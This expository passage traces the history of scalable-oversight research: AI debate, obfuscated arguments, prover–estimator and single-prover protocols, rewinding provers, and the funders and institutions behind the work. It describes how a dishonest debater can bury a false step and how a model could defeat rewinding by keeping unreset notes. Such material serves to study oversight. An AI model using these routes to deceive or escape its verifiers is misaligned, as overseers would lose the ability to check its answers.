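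Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument in *Debate update* (December 2020). Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but the argument is long, only a few of its steps are wrong, and neither debater knows which.

They illustrated the problem with factoring. Suppose Alice claims that 8,051 is prime. If it were not, it would have a prime factor no larger than 89, so she claims separately that it has no factor from 2 to 45 and that it has none from 46 to 89. A standard test shows that 8,051 is not prime without revealing a factor. Both debaters therefore know that one of her two claims is false, but Bob can tell which only by finding that 8,051 is 83 × 97. That is easy for a number this small, but for a product of two primes with 300 digits each, he would have to choose the correct half of the remaining range about 1,000 times in a row.

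Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate. Bob could explain to the judge that factoring is hard, so his failure to find a factor proves little. But they had a more general method that leaves fewer clues. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that neither debater can settle. She claims that A is true and that A implies F. Since F is false, exactly one of these claims is false, and which one depends on A. She then splits each claim the same way, using new statements. After 20 rounds there are about a million claims, and exactly one of them is false. A judge who checks 1,000 at random has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it.

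The researchers could construct long arguments with a hard-to-find error for all the physics questions they had been studying. The judge cannot simply reject long arguments, because honest ones can be just as long, and a single mistake would ruin them just as easily. In both cases, one debater says there is probably no error, and the other says there is one somewhere. Checking individual steps is unlikely to help the judge tell the two apart, because every step in the honest argument is correct and so is almost every step in the dishonest one.

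This removed most of the advantage that debate had in the theorems. Barnes and Christiano argued that if the debaters can do only polynomial work, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA. MA is like NP, except that the verifier may toss coins while checking the proof and has a small chance of error. They thought the problem might also limit amplification, since a person can split a question into subquestions that the model cannot answer.

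Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that perfect play might be too hard to compute. The human debates added evidence that a dishonest debater can often deliberately make it too hard, in ordinary language and on ordinary topics.

One reader of the post proposed that both debaters write out their whole arguments before the debate, so that each could quote any unsupported passage in the other's. The reply was that this works, but only for arguments short enough to write down. Three years later, theorists proved results about similar debates.

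### Doubly-efficient debate

In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, all at Google DeepMind, introduced doubly-efficient debate, in which the honest debater must be able to win with only polynomial work, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. They regarded this requirement as a formal version of the hope that telling the truth is easier than lying.

In their model, the debaters argue about the result of following a set of instructions for T steps. Some steps require a human judgement, such as whether a clause in a contract is clear, and the theorists represent that judgement as an oracle. During training, the debaters predict from their own knowledge what a person would answer. Only the judge's queries go to an actual person, so these queries determine how much human labour each debate needs.

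With a judge whose answers never vary, the protocol has three steps:

1. Alice writes out every step of the computation, including the human judgements she predicts.
2. Bob names a step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step alone, consulting a person if the step calls for it.

Bob can check Alice's work by following the instructions himself, and he will have a wrong step to name only if she made one. Each debater's work is roughly proportional to T log T, while the number of human judgements stays the same however large T is. The judge uses cross-examination to get the few symbols that matter without reading the whole transcript. Without cross-examination, the debaters can play the halving game, but the judge's work then grows with the memory that the computation uses.

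People disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also considered an oracle that answers "yes" with some probability. Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. At one step, Alice leaves out a study and says a rater would find a clear flaw in it with probability 3/4. If Bob disputes this, the judge shows the study to raters, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4. If Bob does not object, the debaters draw a random number to decide the answer at that step and continue. Each contributes a number between 0 and 1, and they use the fractional part of the sum, so neither can rig the draw.

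This version works well only if small errors in the probabilities have little effect on the final answer. The theorem measures this effect with a number K. If every probability changes by a small amount, the chance of a final "yes" can change by at most K times that amount. Suppose a plan passes only if 1,000 independent judgements all come out "yes". If each does so 99.9 per cent of the time, the plan passes 37 per cent of the time. At 99.8 per cent each, it passes 14 per cent of the time. A change of 0.001 in each probability shifts the result by about 0.23, so K is more than 200.

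The number of human judgements grows with K², so the protocol saves labour only if K is much smaller than the square root of T, which is about 32 for a task of 1,000 steps. When Bob objects, the published protocol takes 192 × (150K)² × log 100 samples of human judgement, or about 20 million even when K is 1. The authors also checked the theorem in Lean, with different constants. The theorem shows that the amount of human judgement need not grow with the length of the task, but not that this amount is practical.

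The results also cover tasks for which Alice has to invent the plan herself. She then writes out the plan, an argument that it will work, and all the steps. The argument must be short enough to write out and clear enough that a person could check all of it, given enough time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoided obfuscation by giving up the exponentially long arguments that had made debate so attractive in 2018. Their paper cites Barnes and Christiano's forum posts for both cross-examination and obfuscated arguments, so academic theorists were working on a method and a problem that had first appeared in informal writing.

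### Prover–estimator debate

In May 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) outlined how developers might use debate to argue that an AI system is safe. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* still listed a solution to obfuscated arguments among the missing pieces. A month later, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed a game in which Alice and Bob have different jobs:

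1. Alice, the prover, breaks her argument into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. They continue with that subclaim, until what remains is simple enough for a person to judge.

In the older game, Bob lost if he could not find the flaw in Alice's argument. Now Bob assigns probabilities to Alice's claims, and she loses if she cannot find a flaw in them. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime. She divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Bob knows from a quick test that one range does contain a factor, but not which one, so he gives each of her 1,000 subclaims a 99.9 per cent chance of being true. Alice cannot show that he is wrong about a particular range unless she knows where the factor is,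 and she does not know either.

According to the 2025 theorem, an honest Bob with computing power comparable to Alice's wins on average against a dishonest Alice. The proof constructs Bob's strategy by repeatedly playing Alice against herself. This works only once Alice's strategy is fixed, so in the theorem's version of the game, Alice commits to a strategy before Bob responds.

An honest Alice has a harder time than before, because Bob can spread small doubts across a sound argument. Suppose her conclusion requires all of 1,000 subclaims to be true, and they are. Bob can again give each one a 99.9 per cent chance of being true, as though exactly one were false. He is off by only a tenth of a percentage point on each subclaim, but together these errors are enough to defeat the conclusion.

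The theorem therefore guarantees an honest Alice a win only if she has a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on very small changes in the probabilities. Suppose she finds another argument, whose conclusion holds as long as at least 900 of the 1,000 subclaims are true. To deny that conclusion, Bob must claim that at most 899 are true, so his probabilities must average less than 90 per cent. If all the subclaims are true, Alice can choose one where he is wrong by at least ten percentage points.

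For software, a stable argument might be a set of tests so thorough that the code is probably right even if Bob doubts each test a little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider stability a reasonable requirement when people's judgements are imprecise. Alice needs only one stable argument, and training should reward her for finding it. If she has none, she loses even when she is right, which makes the method less useful but does not let false claims through.

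The first version of the paper had a mistake in its main theorem. It defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, the chance that one subclaim is true given the answers to others. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the mistake and corrected it by using the probability of each subclaim on its own. They are co-authors of the July 2026 revision.

No one yet knows how many important arguments are stable. The amount of computation Bob needs may also be a problem in practice. According to a list of open problems from UK AISI, it depends on the number of levels in the argument, the number of subclaims at each level, the degree of stability and the error allowed. UK AISI asks whether theorists can remove any of these factors. It also asks whether a later protocol could add cross-examination and bring back counterarguments, which the original debaters could make but Bob cannot.

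The 2025 paper also credits older theory more than its predecessors did. It says that Chandra and colleagues introduced the question in 1981 "with different terminology", and notes that Canetti and colleagues used a similar model to delegate computation to untrusted servers. Neither work appears in the reference list of the 2018 or 2023 paper.

### Why results should hold for every oracle

All these protocols treat human judgement as a black box, or oracle, so their guarantees need to hold whatever judgements it returns. Complexity theorists say that a result relativizes if it holds for every oracle. UK AISI's alignment team has argued that an interactive proof result is relevant to AI safety only if it relativizes. Guan and colleagues give a further reason for this requirement: nobody knows what abilities future AI systems will have, and an oracle can represent any of them.

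Many of the best-known results, including IP = PSPACE, fail this test because sum-check requires the oracle to answer questions that no person could. The halving game and doubly-efficient debate pass because the judge only asks the oracle questions that could have come up in the original task.

One can weaken the requirement that results relativize by letting the parties also query an algebraic extension of the oracle, a polynomial that agrees with it on ordinary questions and has values for other inputs. Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed in 2009 that IP = PSPACE still holds with this extra access. Engineers can construct such an extension for a database, but nobody has one for a person. The case for requiring results to relativize is therefore strongest when the oracle represents human judgement.

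### One prover instead of two

Adding a second debater is one way to satisfy the requirement, because an opponent can point out a false answer. In July 2026, Chen, Kalai and Xi of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked in *How to Avoid Debate* whether one prover could be enough. Debate works only if the two systems have the right incentives and equal abilities, and one of them tells the truth. The researchers thought these conditions might not hold in practice.

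A single prover cannot replace debate for every task. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no efficient interactive proof works for all computations that consult an oracle. Suppose the task is to decide whether the number of "yes" answers among a million human judgements is odd. One false answer changes the result. In a debate, Bob could name the false answer and the judge would check it, but with only one prover, the verifier would have to check all million.

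Chen and colleagues therefore concentrated on robust tasks, whose result stays the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. Their simplest protocol uses cryptography:

1. The prover carries out the task and records every question to the oracle and every answer.
2. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, which prevents it from changing the record later.
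3. It proves, by a standard cryptographic method, that the recorded answers lead to the result it claims.
4. The verifier picks some entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and asks the oracle whether the answers are right.

Suppose a false result requires more than 1 per cent of the recorded answers to be wrong. If the protocol checks 200 answers, it misses all the wrong ones about 13 per cent of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). With 1,000 checks, this happens less than once in 20,000 attempts. Neither probability depends on how many judgements the whole task requires.

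Chen and colleagues also gave versions that are secure against a prover with unlimited computing power, though the verifier has to do more work. These build on interactive proofs of proximity, in which the verifier reads only a small part of the input and has to reject only inputs that are far from correct. Tasks in which later questions depend on earlier answers are difficult, because the prover could adjust one part of its record to suit another. The researchers prevent this by having the prover first send checksums, short summaries that tie it to a single record.

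It is unclear how many important tasks are robust. Brown-Cohen's group and Chen's both use the example of a long legal contract, which may fail because of a single bad clause. Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer, but this alone does not solve the problem. Suppose five people judge each of 1,000 clauses, and the contract passes only if every clause wins a majority. Three wrong answers on one clause can change the result, so the task tolerates only two wrong answers in 5,000, or 0.04 per cent. The cryptographic protocol then requires 5,000 checks, as many as there are answers in the whole task. Chen and colleagues left open how redundancy might make tasks robust in general.

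They also found a protocol for tasks that are not robust, provided that a low-degree polynomial describes the oracle. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes its questions and another that encodes the answers. The verifier compares them at a single random point, which will almost certainly expose a false answer, as in sum-check. The verifier needs only one query to the oracle, but that query may not correspond to any ordinary question, so the method works better when the oracle is a database than when it is a person.

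In all these protocols, the verifier has a description of what the prover is supposed to compute and lacks only the resources to compute it. Chen and colleagues listed the case where nobody can describe the computation as an open problem. That case includes many of the tasks for which people most want scalable oversight.

### Rewinding the prover

Later in 2026, Guan, Kalai, Xi and colleagues used the fact that a developer can save an AI model's state, ask it a question, and then restore the saved state, so that the model has no memory of having answered. People can't do this with an ordinary untrusted party.

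In their protocol, the prover works out a long record of the computation, including every claimed oracle answer, but doesn't send it. Before asking for each symbol of the record, the verifier resets the prover to its state just after fixing the record. The reset erases any earlier questions, so the prover cannot adjust its replies to fit them. The record is written in an error-correcting code, which spreads any change over many symbols and lets the verifier detect false records from a small sample. Finally, the verifier checks a few of the claimed answers with the oracle, as in the protocol for robust tasks.

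The method requires the task to be robust, but it needs neither a truthful second debater nor cryptography. The verifier prepares once for each set of instructions. After that, its work depends on the lengths of the input and output and on how robust the task is, but barely on the length of the computation. The prover's work is proportional to the work of doing the task.

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on the handwritten digits from the 2018 debate experiment. Their oracle, like the judge in that experiment, was a classifier that guesses a digit from six pixels. The task was to decide whether most of a large set of random six-pixel views of one image supported a given digit. As the number of views rose from 256 to 67 million, the verifier's typical number of oracle queries stayed between 74 and 80, and its chance of accepting a false result was less than one in a trillion.

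At the largest size, the verifier took about an eighth as long as direct computation, but the prover took about 60 times as long. With fewer than about seven million views, even the verifier took longer than direct computation. Guan and colleagues admitted that a verifier could estimate a simple majority just as well without a prover, by sampling about as many views itself. They had also selected 50 images for which the task was robust. The experiment shows that the protocol runs and how its computation time grows, but not that it would help with a realistic oversight task.

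The guarantee also requires the verifier to restore everything. If the model can save notes in storage that the verifier does not rewind, it can use them to coordinate its answers, and the proof no longer applies.

Rewinding closely resembles the 2019 cross-examination rule, in which Bob questions a saved copy of Alice. Guan and colleagues cite Barnes's post on obfuscated arguments but not the earlier post that introduced cross-examination. They instead relate their model to the multi-prover proofs of 1988 and show that the two have the same power, since a restored prover is much like a second prover kept apart from the first. They may have known about the 2019 rule, because they cite the 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, which uses it.

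### What the AI proofs of October 2026 change

Guan and colleagues avoided cryptography partly because of recent progress in complexity theory. They cite OpenAI's *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* and a paper by Claude that gives a faster-than-exponential algorithm for a standard NP problem, both from October 2026. They also cite a paper that assumes these results and derives a faster-than-exponential algorithm for the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, whose difficulty protects much of the world's encrypted communication.

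These results do not break the protocols in *How to Avoid Debate*. The one-query protocol assumes that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the short integer solution problem, which is to find small whole numbers that satisfy a set of equations modulo a large number. The new algorithms concern other problems and do not run in polynomial time. But similar progress on this problem might force users to choose much larger numbers to stay secure, which would make the protocol slower. A polynomial-time algorithm for the problem would remove the protocol's guarantee.

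The original debate theorem, doubly-efficient debate, rewinding and the versions of Chen's protocol that withstand unlimited computing power do not assume that any problem is hard to solve. They depend instead on assumptions about the AI systems and the task that no result in complexity theory can establish, for example that one debater is honest, that the prover forgets, or that a few wrong answers do not matter.

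### Learned models that prove their answers

Other researchers applied interactive proofs to machine learning without using debate. In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2021), Shafi Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff considered a client who has a little data and wants to know whether a rule learned by someone else is nearly as accurate as the best rule of its kind. They showed that, for some kinds of rule, the client can check this with an untrusted prover's help, using far fewer examples than learning the rule would take.

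Also in 2021, Cem Anil, Guodong Zhang, Yuhuai Wu and Roger Grosse introduced prover–verifier games, in which the prover and verifier are both neural networks. The verifier learns to give correct answers, while the prover learns to persuade it of a particular answer, right or wrong. The researchers hoped that the verifier would learn to accept only messages that a prover with a false answer could not produce. In their small experiments, the verifier often remained reliable even when they stopped training it and kept optimising the prover's messages against it.

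In *Models that prove their own correctness* (2024), Noga Amit, Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Rothblum instead trained a model to give an answer and then convince a fixed verifier, whose reliability they could prove, that the answer is right. One task was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 252 and 105, the model should answer 21 and add that 21 = 5 × 105 − 2 × 252. The verifier checks that 21 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. The equation shows that any number that divides both 252 and 105 also divides 21, so no common divisor can be larger than 21.

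The verifier rejects false answers to every question, but the model is guaranteed to prove its true answers only for most questions of the kind it trained on. If training goes badly, the model fails more often to convince the verifier, but the verifier does not become easier to fool. Chen and colleagues point out that this method is for computations that already have interactive proofs. It therefore does not help with an oracle that represents human judgement.

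All three works came out after *AI safety via debate*, so it could have influenced them. The case for a separate origin is strongest for the two that Goldwasser co-wrote, because she had helped invent interactive proofs and the theory of delegating computation, and checking an untrusted learner is a natural next step from that work. The case is less clear for Anil and colleagues, because their game, like debate, trains a network to persuade a weaker judge.

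Citations in the debate literature are firmer evidence of influence in the other direction. The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate cites 2022 work on classifiers that justify their outputs through an interactive proof. The prover–estimator debate paper cites both Anil's group and Amit's, and describes their work as applying single-prover proofs to machine learning. Chen and colleagues likewise discuss these studies separately from debate, under the heading "trustworthy machine learning".

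By 2026 researchers were combining the two lines of research. Kalai co-wrote both of that year's papers on single-prover oversight. The papers' problem, including the use of an oracle for human judgement, comes from the research on debate, and most of their methods come from the theory of delegation and interactive proofs. Guan and colleagues trace the use of interactive proofs for scalable oversight to *AI safety via debate*, although that paper cited no work on interactive proofs.

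## The people, funders and institutions behind the work

Between 2015 and 2018, the people who developed scalable oversight had close personal and financial ties to effective altruism. Academic theorists became more involved from 2023, and a British government programme now funds some of them. Acknowledgements and grant records document both sets of ties, but they mainly show who knew whom and who paid whom. Judging whether a contact or a grant affected the content of an idea requires comparing dates and texts.

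### Whom the authors thanked

Amodei and colleagues thanked 29 people by name in *Concrete Problems*. At least four had close ties to effective altruism. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, had co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. Nick Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky worked at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Daniel Dewey had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Nick Bostrom's research institute at Oxford. Karnofsky wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) that he identified as part of the effective altruism community.

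Amodei and colleagues thanked nine people for detailed feedback and 20 for discussions and comments. The larger group included Ord, Beckstead, Karnofsky and Dewey, but most of the others in it were machine-learning researchers, including Jeff Dean, Ian Goodfellow and Chelsea Finn. Most of the nine worked at Google, DeepMind or OpenAI, though they also included Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute (FLI).

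Acknowledgments like this one prove that a person was in contact with the authors, but they don't prove authorship. Geoffrey Irving is on the same list, yet the paper's section on scalable oversight contains nothing like the debate method he published two years later.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving and his co-authors acknowledged many useful discussions, particularly with the philosopher David Manley, at a retreat on AI strategy that FHI ran in January 2018. People close to the movement were therefore discussing debate about four months before the paper came out. The acknowledgement does not specify what they contributed, and Irving credits his conversations with Christiano about amplification as the origin of the idea.

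The authors also thanked Catherine Olsson and Julia Galef, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, specifically for conversations about belief bias, people's tendency to accept arguments for what they already believe. None of the 15 people they thanked was known for work on interactive proofs, and the paper cites no such work either.

### The 2015 grant for human oversight

*Concrete Problems* credits a single research grant, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had awarded to Christiano. The grant came from what FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* calls the first peer-reviewed grants programme for AI safety. Elon Musk announced a $10 million donation after an FLI conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. According to FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, the institute chose 37 teams and planned to award them about $7 million. Open Philanthropy supplied $1,186,000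 of this, about a sixth, and Musk supplied the rest.

Christiano received $50,000 for a project, and the Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023) reproduces his summary of it. He proposed a system that would do what a human operator would have done if involved. He named two difficulties: the system might predict the operator wrongly, and the operator might have to oversee "domains that are too complex for them to reason about unaided". The second is the harder question, and he raised it with a funder a year before *Concrete Problems* left it out of its narrower definition.

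Christiano's idea predated the funding. He posted *Approval directed agents*, which also relies on predicting an overseer's judgement, on 1 December 2014, before the conference and Musk's donation. The grant was also small. In its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute*, Open Philanthropy was surprised that many of the projects cost only about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect to spend on one graduate student. Christiano's entire award was smaller than that annual project cost.

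A funder can still influence a field by choosing among existing ideas. Dario Amodei, who was advising Open Philanthropy, sat on the review panel. He argued for 11 proposals in the first round. Ten advanced, and four eventually received grants. Open Philanthropy believed that the ten would not have advanced without his support, but it did not name them, so there is no way to tell whether Christiano's was one. Amodei and Christiano co-authored *Concrete Problems* the following year.

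The programme also funded people outside the effective altruism community. FLI had nearly 300 applicants, and Open Philanthropy counted eight of the 37 grants as going to people or organisations within that community. It thought those eight would have been somewhat likely to do similar work anyway. Other grants went to academics such as Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University, who wanted AI systems to explain their decisions. Open Philanthropy valued the programme as the first explicit attempt to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety.

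Open Philanthropy also hoped to increase the field's "perceived legitimacy". Anyone who suspects the movement of using universities to make its concerns respectable can cite this openly stated aim. But in the same review, Open Philanthropy said it had become more concerned about the opposite problem, that applicants would describe their proposals as AI safety while continuing research they would have done anyway. That would give the funder less influence over the research than it had hoped for. By 2017 the grantees had published 43 peer-reviewed papers, and Open Philanthropy judged that its money had probably made a relatively small difference to the programme's wider effects.

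### Open Philanthropy and OpenAI

Open Philanthropy made a far larger commitment in March 2017, when it recommended a grant of $30 million for OpenAI's general work, at $10 million a year for three years. Good Ventures, one of the two organisations that created Open Philanthropy, gives the same month and sum in *OpenAI — General Support*. The terms gave Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board, where he and one other member would oversee its work on safety and governance. OpenAI listed him as a board member in a statement a little over two years after its founding.

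Open Philanthropy (2017) disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Amodei and Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Jacob Steinhardt was also an adviser, so by the spring of 2017 three of the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems* were advising Open Philanthropy.

Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to encourage alignment research, "to the extent that there is promising work to be done". In its published reasons for the grant, Open Philanthropy did not ask for amplification, debate or any other method. OpenAI had started the negotiations by approaching Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. At first, OpenAI's founders had stressed distributing AI widely, while Open Philanthropy thought that some breakthroughs might need to stay secret.

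Christiano described bootstrapping in 2014, HCH in January 2016 and capability amplification in October 2016, all before the grant, so it cannot have produced any of them. The amplification experiments and the debate paper both came out in 2018, while OpenAI was receiving the money. The grant may have helped pay for them, and Karnofsky's presence may have made it easier to do such work at a company mainly concerned with advancing AI. But OpenAI had other large sources of revenue and might have published both papers without the grant.

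Open Philanthropy also said it could improve connections between OpenAI and groups such as FHI, which it also funded. The FHI retreat where people discussed debate took place ten months later. That timing is consistent with Open Philanthropy having played a role, but OpenAI's staff already had their own connections to FHI, and no published document shows that Open Philanthropy arranged their visit.

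In one case, the funder clearly knew of the ideas before it funded the researchers. Karnofsky made the case for working on AI risk in an essay now online as Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Among the technical problems worth funding, he listed those arising from an approach in "a series of blog posts by Paul Christiano". The essay predates *Concrete Problems*, because Karnofsky added a reference to the paper on 24 June 2016. Christiano's blog had therefore helped shape the funder's view of the field before the paper introduced the term "scalable oversight".

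Christiano later became a funder himself. In *Funding for alignment research*, Christiano (2017) planned to give about $120,000 that year to independent researchers at a standard rate of $10,000 a month, enough to support one person for a year. His list of suggested topics included amplification, informed oversight and the question of how few reward labels a learner needs. He wanted projects outside the usual research paradigms of machine learning, or researchers with unusual backgrounds, and he admitted that the list favoured topics he considered important. He had published the main ideas on the list before he offered the funding.

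### Members of the movement and people who shared its worry

Not all of these funders belonged to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy did, by its director's own account. Musk gave much more to the 2015 programme and also funded OpenAI, but his connection to this work is through his concern about AI rather than membership of the movement. FLI had many links to effective altruists, but its grants supported a wide range of academics. Google employed three *Concrete Problems* authors and had commercial reasons to want reliable AI.

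Researchers are harder to classify. Christiano is the clearest case of someone close to the movement. He advised Open Philanthropy and, as Filan mentioned when introducing him, was a research associate at FHI and a board member of Ought, the organisation that reviewed his amplification schemes. He had also co-founded SPARC, a summer maths camp for high-school students that the Center for Applied Rationality ran and the 2015 FLI programme helped to fund.

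His reasons for choosing the subject were also close to the movement's. He has said he started from a utilitarian view, on which more people matter more, and asked what could permanently change the course of civilisation. One answer was a transfer of control to AI systems with different aims from ours. This explains why a young theorist spent years on a problem that few academics took seriously, but not why he proposed to solve it with trees of subquestions.

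No comparable links to effective altruism are known for all of Amodei's co-authors. Amodei lived with Karnofsky and advised his organisation, which shows that he was close to effective altruists but not that he shared all their views. *Concrete Problems* lists Irving in its acknowledgements, which is even weaker evidence that he was close to effective altruists or shared their views.

### Academic training and publication

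Christiano published most of his early posts on amplification while he was a doctoral student in theoretical computer science at Berkeley, where he finished in 2017. Irving, by contrast, wrote his doctoral thesis at Stanford on simulating solids and fluids, and later worked at Google on using neural networks to prove theorems. He could clearly use complexity theory, but unlike Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Tauman Kalai, he had not spent his career on interactive proofs.

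The early work on oversight took a long time to reach academic conferences. Christiano, Jan Leike, Amodei and others did publish a paper on learning from human preferences at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2017, but it described training existing kinds of systems on human comparisons. The more speculative proposals had less success at conferences. The debate paper's reference list gives the amplification paper as "in review" in 2018, but Chen and colleagues still cited it as a preprint in 2026, along with the debate paper and DeepMind's paper on recursive reward modelling. For obfuscated arguments and the case for relativizing results, they cited posts on the AI Alignment Forum.

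Doubly-efficient debate appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024, six years after the first debate paper. In 2025 a cryptography conference published Barbara, Chiesa and Guan's result on the limits of a single prover. Conference acceptance shows when work has taken a form that specialists can assess by their own standards, though not where the idea began. Debate reached that stage after theorists replaced the 2018 paper's analogy with explicit limits on the debaters' computing power.

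### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where Irving is chief scientist, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million for research on alignment and control. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put Open Philanthropy's spending on technical alignment research at around $12 million a year, so the new fund was a substantial addition. The fund later grew to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Other backers include the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, Anthropic, Microsoft and several philanthropic funds, but the published list does not include Coefficient Giving.

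The first round received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in fields including mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. One group, led by the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, is studying how designers might shape an AI's behaviour by choosing what it remembers and forgets.

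The fund's advisers come from both traditions behind scalable oversight. The UK government announced Goldwasser, a founder of the theory of interactive proofs, and Yoshua Bengio as members of the advisory board. Both have won the Turing Award. UK AISI also lists Andrea Lincoln, a theorist at Boston University, and Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the 2018 amplification paper and now runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Goldwasser and Lincoln both gave provable guarantees as a reason for supporting the fund.

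Overlapping roles also occur outside effective altruism. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that received one of the first grants, for a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. AISI says that expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and nothing suggests that Bengio judged his own organisation's proposal. But someone who looked only at names could find the same kind of connections here as in the 2015 programme.

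UK AISI also advertised to the older community through a series on LessWrong, a forum where Yudkowsky and many other writers on AI risk have posted. It said it had deliberately chosen areas that the AI safety community "currently underrates", including complexity theory. In its post on that subject, the Alignment Project suggested that formalising some intuitive ideas about AI security might make them tractable, as the concept of entropy had done for information theory.

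*How to Avoid Debate*, which acknowledges the Alignment Project's support, shows how a funder can influence a research question without determining the answer. In a 2025 forum post, Irving and his colleague Simon Marshall set out a requirement that results must hold for every oracle, and Chen and colleagues started from it. Their question thus came partly from people at the institute that funded them, but their answer was an alternative to debate, the method Irving had helped to invent.

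The grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. Applications have closed. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

### Published accounts of the field's origins

Critics have written more about AI safety as a movement than about any of its methods. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness in the field, draws on Ahmed and colleagues' description of AI safety as an epistemic community, a group of researchers with shared methods and commitments and overlapping funding sources. The grant records support this description for 2015 to 2018. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Ahmed and colleagues also found that the community relied heavily on trust and reputation and that a relatively small group had outsized influence on policy.

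Their worry about intellectual monoculture fits this case less well. Christiano and Yudkowsky both feared advanced AI, but they disagreed deeply about what would work, and Yudkowsky wrote a long critique of amplification. A critic could fairly reply that they still agreed on which problem mattered most, and the funding records offer little evidence against that.

*Whose Safety?* also reports a stronger claim by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace the field's intellectual roots to a second wave of eugenics. They group effective altruism and longtermism with transhumanism and four other overlapping ideologies under the acronym TESCREAL. Some of the influences they describe appear in the early posts, since Christiano drew on both Bostrom and Yudkowsky's institute. But amplification and debate do not depend on any of these ideologies.

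The paper's argument about evaluation is more relevant here. The paper argues that AI companies' safety frameworks determine which evaluations people build, and that those evaluations affect which research can be funded and published. The 2015 programme is an example of this kind of selection, since some proposals advanced because Amodei argued for them. Selection could explain why oversight of very capable AI attracted money when other problems did not, even if every method came from elsewhere.

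Roytburg and Miller link scalable oversight to superintelligence and pair the problem of harmful side effects with Bostrom's story of an AI that turns everything into paperclips. The first link fits Christiano's grant proposal better than *Concrete Problems*, where the overseer lacks only time.

Some participants have also given the movement partial credit. In 2016 Karnofsky wrote that the attention AI risk had received was "significantly (though not exclusively)" due to effective altruists. He first encountered the idea in 2007 and assumed that experts had good reasons to ignore it, but later concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise. He was hardly neutral, though he had once been a sceptic. His claim is about attention to the risk, not the invention of ways to supervise AI.

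Other histories give the movement a smaller place. *Studying People to Study AI* acknowledges criticism of the movement's influence but traces the field to older academic subjects, including safety engineering, and dates its formal development to the mid-2010s. This account works for the general study of accidents but is less convincing for amplification and debate, because the researchers who proposed those methods cited neither safety engineering nor science and technology studies as a source.

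Theorists can also make the academic contribution look earlier than it was. Chen and colleagues place the 2018 debate paper in a line of work that uses tools from interactive proofs, and write that researchers came to study debate because they wanted results that hold for every oracle. That reasonably describes why theorists study debate now, but Irving's known explanation of why he preferred such results dates from April 2019, eleven months after he and his co-authors published the game.
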